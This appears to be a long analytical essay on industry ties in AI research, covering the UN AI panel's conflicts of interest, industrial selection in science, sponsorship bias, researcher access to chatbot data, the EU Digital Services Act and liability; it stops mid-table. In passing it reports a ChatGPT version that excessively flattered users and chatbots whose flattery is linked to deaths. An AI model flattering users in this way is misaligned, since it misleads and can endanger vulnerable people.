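Four members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a research scientist at Microsoft, as members. Their employers have a stake in the panel's conclusions. But these members also know the industry from the inside, and four people out of 40 cannot decide what a report says.

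The European Union has stricter rules for its own scientific panel on AI. It excludes anyone who works for or has a contract with a provider of AI systems, and it asks candidates to declare other interests, including any relevant interests of close relatives. Oweke writes that the governments negotiating the UN panel widely agreed on protecting it from technology companies. But they could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own.

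On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This complaint differs from the one about salaries because a panel member can have such a tie without ever receiving money from an AI company, for instance if an investor in Anthropic also funds the member's laboratory. A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's judgement, but acknowledging one is not an admission that it changed the panel's findings.

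In its preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) stated that members serve in a personal capacity and have each promised not to accept instructions from any government "or other source". According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, members must also disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Both statements came before Ahmed's article, so they do not answer his specific claims. A promise to refuse instructions also does little about donors who give no instructions but support researchers whose views they already share.

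The preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI lists the panel's donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It says the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the report gave no amounts or conditions for the funding and included no declarations of members' interests, but stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". Elsewhere, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

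The report does not appear to favour the companies. It links flattering chatbots to documented deaths and warns that a small number of firms hold too much of the technology. Tucker and colleagues were more concerned that it gave frontier models and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that these priorities matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Donors who care about catastrophic risk might well support such researchers, so a tie through donors could affect which dangers a panel emphasises without making it gentler on companies. But scientists who sincerely considered those dangers the most serious would have written much the same report.

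The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

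## Do company ties change what researchers study and find?

By choosing carefully whom to fund, a company can change what a whole field seems to have found without changing anyone's mind. A professor who accepts its grant may keep doing the same research, but the grant usually lets them do more of it.

### How honest papers can mislead

Suppose 100 research groups study whether a chatbot makes its users dependent. Fifty follow users for a year and find harm in 80% of their papers. The other fifty run one-week experiments and find harm in 20%. The chatbot's maker then funds 25 of the groups that run one-week experiments, so each publishes three papers instead of one.

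| | Papers before funding | Papers reporting harm | Papers after funding | Papers reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Year-long studies** | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| **One-week experiments** | 50 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| **All papers** | 100 | 50 (50%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |

The share of papers reporting harm falls from half to 40%, although nobody has hidden a result or written anything false. The effect can also continue after the funding ends. If students learn their methods from the groups that publish most, two-thirds of the next generation will run one-week experiments. Even if the company then stopped paying and every group went back to publishing one paper each, only 40% of papers would report harm.

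The arithmetic is the same whichever method is right. If the changes measured in the year-long studies would have happened without the chatbot, the company's money would make the literature more accurate. Readers can also avoid being misled by comparing results by method instead of counting papers, because 80% of the year-long studies still find harm. But a legislator may hear only that most studies found no harm.

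Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which doctors hoped would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might endanger patients. His group tested them by counting deaths. Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs stopped the irregular beats, which took days or weeks instead of years.

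Drug companies mostly funded researchers who used the quick measure, and they arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. By the mid-1980s even researchers without company money were using the measure. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

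Morganroth held the same views before and after companies funded him, so nobody had to corrupt him. However, the quick measure was also much cheaper, and it might have spread without the companies' help. Winkle's case is harder to describe as innocent selection. After he found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies funding him cancelled his contracts. Other researchers could see that a bad result might lose them funding.

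Holman and Bruner simulated communities of 20 researchers to check whether a company could skew research by choosing whom to fund, without corrupting anyone. The researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do slightly better without the drug, but each researcher's method measures success a little differently. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, and newcomers tend to copy the most productive researchers. The researchers weigh evidence rationally and ignore who pays them, but the more the company spent, the less likely they were to reach the right answer.

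Public money could make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers, it gave extra money to people whom the company had already made productive. The funder helped only when it ignored work that the company had paid for. Real cardiologists argued about whose method was better, but the simulated researchers never do, so the model probably overstates how easily a field can be misled.

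### What drug trials show

Medicine has the best direct evidence on whether sponsors get more favourable results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. In this table, a ratio of 1 means no difference.

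| What favoured the sponsor's product | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether it works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on its harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Yet sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random. They did better on one check, keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A careful reader of a single sponsored trial might therefore find nothing wrong with it.

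*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders, to account for the possibility that companies pay for trials of better drugs. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

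Most of this difference arose because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well. The difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller among trials registered publicly before they began, since registration makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen longer trials, different doses or different kinds of patients to favour their drugs, though they may have made choices that her data did not record.

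The finding about publication applies fairly well to AI research that a company controls, because publication review could create the same kind of gap. It applies less to a professor with an unrestricted grant, and Oostrom's results do not show how much the hope of another grant matters.

The size of the gap in drug research is a poor guide to its size in AI research. Most of the drug evidence concerns whether a product works, while academics' worries about AI mainly concern harm. Cochrane had only four papers on harm, and its result was very imprecise. Drug trials also tend to use standard measures, whereas people who study chatbots often have to decide for themselves what counts as dependence or manipulation. This gives AI researchers more room to reach a convenient answer, so the gap could be larger than in medicine, though it could also be smaller.

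Bak-Coleman and colleagues show how much the choice of statistical threshold can matter in research on Facebook. Meta's researchers accepted a result as evidence that Facebook improved well-being if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. In a joint study with academics, people who stopped using the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. This result would have passed the 10% threshold, but the researchers treated it as no effect because it failed a stricter test after they corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined.

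That comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose a standard to protect Meta. Researchers who test many outcomes should correct for the number of tests, because some results will look significant by chance. Different teams also ran the two studies for different purposes. The more serious problem is that a company can try several designs in private and publish only the one that suits it.

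### What ties look like in social media research

Social media research is closer to generative AI research than medical research is, since both depend on a few technology companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, examines 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It identifies authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or written papers with their staff. It counts only ties within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

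At least one author had a disclosable tie in 49% of the papers, but only 20% mentioned any tie to industry. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, about 95 (42%) had a disclosable tie. Those papers make up 32% of the collection, which fits the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Authors may have misunderstood the rules or thought an old joint paper too trivial to mention, so a missing declaration is not necessarily an attempt to deceive.

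Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the collection almost always had a tie. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies approaching the best-known experts.

Papers with company ties received about twice as much attention, including citations, news stories and mentions in policy documents, as papers without them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* similarly found that company-funded AI papers are cited more. Bak-Coleman's team could not tell whether the extra attention came from better data, company publicity or the researchers' fame.

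The team also sorted the papers into five subjects according to the sources they cited. Company ties were more common than expected in work on sharing misinformation, less common than expected in work on the platforms themselves, and about as common as expected in work on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, although each paper received only about half as many citations. Company support may therefore have made the sharing of misinformation a prominent subject by increasing the number of papers about it, much as in the invented example.

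The groups are small, with between 31 and 82 papers each, and the team compared the papers' topics, not their conclusions. The results are reasonable evidence that researchers with company ties study different topics from other researchers, but not that they find less harm when they study the same topics.

### Is only one paper in five independent?

According to the study, at most one paper in five was free of company ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. Of the 295 papers, 194 had known ties among their authors or editors, and 101 did not. Journals rarely name their reviewers, but 82 reviewers of 49 papers had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had recent ties. If each of the 101 papers had two reviewers like these, the chance that at least one of the two had a tie would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. That would add about 51 papers and bring the share with ties to 83%. The team's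 own estimate is 79.9%, with a range of 74% to 85%.

The figure of 194 looks too high. Authors had ties on about 145 papers and editors on about 58, so the total could reach 194 only if very few papers had both. If the overlap were what chance would suggest, the total would be about 175. Using that lower total would barely change the estimate, because about half of the papers removed would be counted again for their reviewers' ties, and the final figure would be 80%.

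The assumption about reviewers matters more, because people who agree to be named may have more or fewer ties than those who stay anonymous. Papers without tied authors or editors may also come from subjects in which reviewers have fewer ties, which would make the estimate too high. But the team probably missed many ties. When it checked editors' CVs, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

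The study's definition of "independent" is also strict. A paper about YouTube counts as tied if one of its reviewers had co-written another paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier, though few people would expect that to affect the review. The estimate measures how often a company had some connection to the people who produced or judged a paper, but it cannot show how often the connection made a difference.

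### The missing comparison for generative AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared company-tied and independent research on the same harm from generative AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language technology, takes its evidence that conflicts of interest distort results from medicine and nutrition. One review of nutrition research found that, compared with studies without industry money, studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. That gap is far larger than the one Cochrane found, even allowing for differences in how the reviews measured it, so a figure from one industry is a poor guide to another.

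The closest substitute is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the test properly). Developers averaged 0.77 when reporting on their own models, while outsiders averaged 2.64.

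This large gap partly reflects how Reuel and colleagues gathered their material. They searched for outside studies of each subject, so those studies all had something to report on it, whereas a developer scored zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure detail, and a detailed report can still reach a flattering conclusion. Profit doesn't fully explain developers' silence either. Universities that released models averaged 0.77 in their launch reports, only a little above companies' 0.56, and non-profits scored the same as companies.

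Interviews with ten people involved in developing or overseeing models give some support to a commercial explanation. Developers reported much more about environmental costs before late 2023 than afterwards, so they evidently knew how to report them. One company interviewee said that firms "don't want to make themselves look bad" and therefore reported nothing. Another said that the political climate had led their company to play down bias. These are two people's opinions, but they had little to gain by voicing them.

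*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* combines 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants, but that is too few trials to make the missing comparison between research with and without company ties. If half of them had company ties and the gap was as large as Cochrane's, the seven tied trials would include about one extra favourable result. The paper's summary of the trials also omits who funded them, though it includes participants' age and sex and whether a human helped.

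Independent studies may also be scarce. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 products that use non-generative AI to examine images of the eye. Only 50 of the 131 studies of these products were independent of the manufacturer, and seven products had no published peer-reviewed evidence.

Counting ties among a company's defenders would not settle the matter either. The Examination's *Nine in ten research papers disputing definition of ultraprocessed foods* (October 2026) described a review of papers that criticised NOVA, the leading system for classifying such foods. In the review, 91% of the papers had at least one author with financial ties to the food industry. That is suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how common such ties are among NOVA's supporters. A high figure on both sides would mainly mean that food companies fund a lot of nutrition research.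 A count of ties among researchers who think chatbots are harmless would need the same comparison.

### The case for working with companies

Researchers with company ties often reply that they held their views before anyone paid them, as Morganroth could truthfully have said. This is a good defence of their honesty, but it does not make the literature more balanced, because industrial selection works by finding people who already hold convenient views. Critics can therefore object to a pattern of funding without accusing anyone of being bought, which Holman and Bruner suggest researchers might find easier to discuss.

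A better argument for collaboration is that companies have data nobody else can get. During the 2020 US election, Meta gave a group of academics privileged access to data and let them run experiments on its platforms that outsiders could not have run, such as changing thousands of people's Facebook feeds. The first results, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that fears about Facebook were overblown, according to *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024).

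One of these experiments compared Facebook's usual algorithm with a chronological feed, and people with the usual algorithm saw less misinformation. But Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm during the experiment to favour more reliable news. An article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, argues that this change probably explains the result. Meta said it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. The academics may have made no mistakes and still measured a feed that most users would not have had a few months later. A company could cause the same problem by updating a chatbot's model during a study.

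Dependence on a company's data also makes results harder to check. In *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, critics of the Meta project object that the academics relied on Meta's systems for classifying content, which other researchers could not examine. These are good reasons to be cautious about such a study, but weaker reasons to refuse the data, because the experiment could not have been done without Meta's help.

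Researchers with company ties also publish results that hurt companies. Several who had received drug companies' money helped lead the trial that exposed the heart drugs, and OpenAI's joint trial with MIT linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness. Two of the four researchers behind the social media study belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. They declared this and still criticised the industry. A tie is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a paper, though Winkle's cancelled contracts suggest that researchers who publish unwelcome results may not keep their funding for long.

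In medicine, collaboration with companies may be the only way for research to reach patients. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals can seldom adopt an AI tool without a company's involvement. It also warns that sponsors prefer short studies, which can leave out long-term effects on patients. Only 18% of diabetes trials had a main measure that mattered directly to patients, such as strokes, loss of sight or quality of life. Blood tests are quicker and give developers much more data to train a model on.

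## Can outsiders study models that are already in use?

Researchers who take no company money still depend on companies to study chatbots that people already use. For example, a researcher who wants to find out whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it would need four kinds of evidence, and the company holds most of them.

| Evidence | What it would show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
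| Conversation logs | How people use the chatbot, and whether it encourages them to keep talking | The company, though users can often export their own |
| Changes in users' lives | Whether they become lonelier or see friends less | The users, who can answer surveys |
| Model versions and standing instructions | Which system each person was talking to | The company |
| The company's own experiments | Whether the chatbot causes the change | The company |

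An outside researcher also has to link chat logs and survey answers from the same people. The logs may show that someone talked to a chatbot for three hours every night and what it said to him, but she may need a survey to learn that he stopped seeing his friends.

The company's experiments are especially valuable because they could settle whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people simply talk to chatbots more, which the trial by MIT and OpenAI could not. For example, a company might show a reminder to take a break to half of its users, chosen at random. If those users averaged 50 minutes a day while the rest averaged 60, and three months later scored half a point lower on a questionnaire about dependence, the ten minutes would probably account for the difference because the groups were chosen at random. The effect would be about 0.05 points for each minute of daily use. This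 calculation assumes that the reminder works only by cutting people's use. If it also makes them think about their habits, the true effect of each minute is smaller.

### Working without the company's help

Outsiders can get some of this evidence themselves by asking users to donate their logs, or by paying volunteers to give up a chatbot for a month, as academics have done with Facebook. Researchers built WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations, by offering free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. But people who know that strangers will read their messages may not confide much, and the loneliest users may be the least willing to give up their chatbot.

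Researchers can also test a model directly, for instance by posing as a lonely teenager and recording the replies. This can break a company's terms of service, which typically forbid users from bypassing safeguards or collecting data automatically, and the company may then close the account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he posted images showing that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films. When he opened new accounts to continue the work, it banned those too.

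The law offers researchers limited help. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt this kind of testing from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the main obstacle was companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change. Some critics of AI companies have also faced legal demands. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several small nonprofits that had opposed its corporate restructuring. These were campaign groups rather than chatbot researchers, but the subpoenas might still make university departments more cautious.

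A study can also fail because the company changes the model halfway through. In the last few days of April 2025, participants in a study of dependence on ChatGPT would have been talking to a version that flattered users excessively. That change was widely noticed, but smaller ones may go unannounced, and a researcher could easily mistake their effects for those of prolonged use. Developers often let API customers choose a dated version, which avoids this problem, but the API lacks the memory and design of the app that lonely people use.

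### Promises not to punish researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts. Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested having universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people in advance, or having companies offer an independent appeal.

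The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* examines how people report the flaws they find in AI models. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models too, but a researcher may tell only one company, or post the prompt on social media. The paper proposes a standard report form, programmes at each company that accept reports on all kinds of flaws, and a central body to pass each report to every developer affected.

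Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the first paper, although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. Other companies' promises at the time mostly protected conventional security research, such as finding a way to steal passwords. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid outsiders to look for ways around their safeguards against biological weapons, but they chose who could take part, and OpenAI required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements.

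A full safe harbour would help most with faults that a researcher can demonstrate in a few messages. User dependence that grows over six months is harder to report, and protecting the researcher from punishment would not give her access to any logs.

### How much do companies disclose?

In October 2026, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* reported that 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed saw developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. The Coalition surveyed its own members, who take no funding from large technology companies. It campaigns for better access to data, so researchers who already struggle to get data have more reason to join.

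The Coalition's announcement doesn't include a sample size, response rate or method. A random sample of 50 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 4 points for 500 people, but neither sample size would correct the bias from surveying only members. The previous year's edition drew on nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, according to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*. In that edition, 60% of respondents said they struggled to get the information they needed, while 85% called a lack of resources their biggest challenge. The surveys are decent evidence that many outsiders are frustrated, but weak evidence of how common that frustration is among AI researchers in general.

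The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on disclosure, with one point for each of 100 indicators a company satisfies. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The Index team compiled reports on the other six from public information and used an AI agent to look for anything the team had missed.

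The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but that drop overstates how much more secretive companies have become. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. The team also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Meta's score still fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, more than a few harder indicators would easily explain, while IBM's and Writer's scores rose.

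*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the use and effects of models after release are among the subjects companies disclose least about. A study of dependence needs this information. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, scored much better than those with consumer products, but few people turn to a model like IBM's Granite for company. The Index also rewards companies for publishing information even if outsiders can't check it. The scores are a year old, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that they are based on models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which newer models have surpassed.

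### Access on the company's terms

Companies sometimes give outside researchers access to data. In June 2026, OpenAI opened its Economic Research Exchange, which lets researchers use approved data about its products to study AI's effects on the economy (OpenAI, 2026). Each project receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, so a six-month project receives $70,000. OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first group, from universities including Chicago, Yale and Berkeley.

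OpenAI selects the projects, partly by how well they fit its own team's priorities. It may also technically screen whoever would analyse the data. Researchers work under a non-disclosure agreement and share interim findings with OpenAI's economists, so the company learns the results before the public does. They design the study and analyse the data independently, but must coordinate publication with OpenAI "to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context".

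An outsider could check an objection about accuracy, privacy or the law. An objection about "appropriate context" is vaguer, and a nervous manager could use it much as Google's managers used their request for a positive tone. The published terms do not explain what happens if OpenAI and a researcher disagree, but they are preliminary, and the signed contracts may be clearer.

Meta gave academics more control in its study of the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, still called the arrangement "independence by permission". He thought the research was rigorous but a poor model for future collaborations, because Meta's staff knew the data much better than the academics did.

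The Exchange may still produce research that OpenAI's critics want. Its list of questions includes which jobs AI displaces and how AI affects students' career choices. Unnamed sources had accused OpenAI of holding back findings or sidelining work on both subjects. A published paper with bad news about either would be strong evidence that the review is light. The first short projects could finish by early 2027.

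The Exchange would be of little use for studying lonely users. A proposal might fit under "household welfare", which covers how people spend their time, but OpenAI says it will not share conversation data "under any circumstances". A researcher could perhaps learn how often people use ChatGPT late at night, but not whether its replies encouraged them to keep talking.

OpenAI's other large offer to universities does even less to help outsiders study models already in use. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the company is giving the access mainly for work in mathematics and the sciences. People who study AI itself had instead asked for the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, a researcher could keep one version running unchanged for years, but she would still know nothing about the people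 using the commercial product.

Outsiders who work inside a company would see more. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published an open letter on how such "embedded evaluators" should operate, including that they should be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members meet this standard, because many share people and donors with the AI industry and the effective altruism movement. One of his examples is Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. But Hedley later organised a public campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so a past job at a company is a poor guide to someone's loyalties. Shared donors are a more serious concern, since a group that loses its main funder may have to close.

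### Are the companies' reasons good ones?

Privacy is the best reason for limiting access. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and removing their names may not protect them. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Researchers can also leak data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got its data on millions of Facebook users from an academic who had collected it through a personality quiz.

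The argument is less convincing from a company whose chatbot already sends readable pieces of conversations to an outside analytics tool, as three of the 20 chatbots in Jazlan and Vekaria's study did. It can hardly object in principle to a university seeing any user data, though it may reasonably demand strict conditions.

Security is a good reason to protect weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say restricting access to them helps prevent misuse. Sharing logs is less dangerous, although some contain prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It also costs money, because engineers have to prepare the data and answer questions about it. A start-up might struggle to pay for that work, but OpenAI has promised more than $250 million for outside scientific research through 2027 and could presumably afford it.

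Companies can reduce most of these risks with tiered access, which means giving more sensitive evidence to fewer people under stricter rules. For the study of lonely users, the tiers might look like this:

| Access | What it could show about dependence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | How many people use the chatbot for hours a day | Totals for very small groups may identify someone |
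| Usage records without conversations, for approved researchers | Whether use rises before or after loneliness does, if users also answer surveys | A leak of people's habits |
| Consenting users' conversations, on secure computers that researchers cannot copy from | Whether the chatbot discourages people from leaving | Exposure of private confessions |
| Joint experiments | Whether the chatbot causes dependence | Harm to vulnerable participants |

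A researcher would need the third and fourth tiers to answer the question properly. With secure computers and consent, the privacy objection to those tiers is fairly weak. But if the company decides who gets access to each tier, it can still reject a study because it fears the result and cite privacy as the reason. Someone else has to make that decision, which is the main advantage of a legal right to data.

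### Europe's data-access law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public. For other data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and makes the request on their behalf. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, children and people's mental well-being.

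On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Fines for not complying can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue.

The designation may not cover ordinary conversation, which would make it less useful for studying lonely users. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in an election should fall under the law, but discussing whom to vote for may not. OpenAI must also assess risks from systems "related" to its search service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as one. Regulators have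 not settled the point. The route for public data would not help much either way, because people's conversations with a chatbot are private.

The vetted route has been slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they applied on 28 October 2025, the day the route opened, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's presidential election. The refusal came on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. Their application had failed five of seven conditions, including those on data security and independence from commercial interests. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were in a language the Irish regulator could not accept.

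Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for some of this but still call Article 40 "a great tool". They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. This is sensible advice for a large university, but it would shut out many of the small nonprofits that do this work.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) reports a Commission official's statement that no researcher had obtained data by then. Accounts from September conflict. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. Twelve days later, *Making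 Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported, from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, that regulators had not approved any applications. Either way, almost no researchers had gained access in the first 11 months.

Even so, Article 40 addresses the companies' objections better than the companies' own programmes address those of researchers. Vetting and security rules deal with most of the privacy problem, and a regulator with no commercial stake in chatbots decides who qualifies. According to Bruns' notes, researchers have also pressed for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which would be the most useful evidence on dependence. But applicants have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues that companies must publish are still superficial.

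The Commission has already fined X under the law's rules on public data. But a researcher who applied for ChatGPT data in January 2027 and waited 80 working days would get an answer around the end of April, and would then have to arrange the transfer with OpenAI. ChatGPT would probably be running on a newer model by then, so she would be wise to request records of the older models too.

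## Which measures narrow the gap?

Giving researchers access to company data addresses only one cause of the gap between academics' concerns and companies' decisions. A researcher with OpenAI's records might prove that ChatGPT makes lonely people more dependent on it, and the company might still earn more by leaving the product unchanged.

| Cause | Measures that act on it | What they would change |
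|---|---|---|
| Sellers do not pay for harm to others | Liability | A harmful release would earn the company less |
| Secrecy | Transparency laws, outside audits, data access, safe harbours | Outsiders would hear of dangers sooner |
| Dependence on company money | Public funding and computing power, disclosure of ties | Academics could work without companies, and readers could see who had not |
| Fear of retaliation | Whistleblower protection | Staff could report a danger and keep their jobs |

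Most of these measures already exist somewhere, but it is much harder to find evidence that any of them changed what a company released or what a researcher found. Some of the best evidence comes from other industries.

### Making companies pay for harm

Lawsuits raise the share of harm that a company bears. In the earlier example, the company no longer gained from an early release once it expected to bear two-thirds of the harm, but courts would have to work very well to reach that share. Suppose half the victims realise that the model harmed them and sue, 40% of those who sue win full compensation, and the company pays five years after the release. If it can earn 10% a year on its money until then, each dollar of compensation costs it about 62 cents today. Its share of the harm is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.62, or about 12%. Courts would have to multiply the damages by eight to make the company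 bear all of the harm, and they seldom do that for ordinary carelessness.

The requirement to prove causation can reduce the share of harm a company pays for to nothing. In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 1,000 heavy users of a chatbot would have become depressed anyway, and the chatbot causes another 500 cases. Each of the 1,500 people then has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the chatbot, so none of them can win on these figures, and the company pays nothing. If the chatbot causes 1,500 extra cases, the chance rises to 60%, so all 2,500 people could win, and the company would pay for 1,000 cases it did not cause. A court could avoid both errors by awarding each person a share of the damages equal to the probability, but few courts do this.

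Those probabilities have to come from research, and the best source would be the experiments companies run on their own users. Liability therefore works better when outsiders can get data, but it also gives companies a reason to withhold that data.

The European Union has tried to make it easier for victims to prove that a product harmed them. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court may presume that a product caused an injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the link is likely. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put them into national law, so they have no track record yet.

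Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s is the best evidence that lawsuits can change how a company offers a chatbot, though senators were proposing a ban at the same time.

Heavier liability can drive useful products off the market. In the mid-1980s, lawsuits over a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus left only one American company making it. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for listed injuries without proof of fault. A similar fund for chatbots would pay victims sooner, but a flat tax would give careless developers no more reason to improve than careful ones. Heavy liability would hurt small developers most, because they have less money for lawyers and insurance. A company might also stop its chatbot from answering medical questions, which would harm people who cannot afford a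 doctor.

### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
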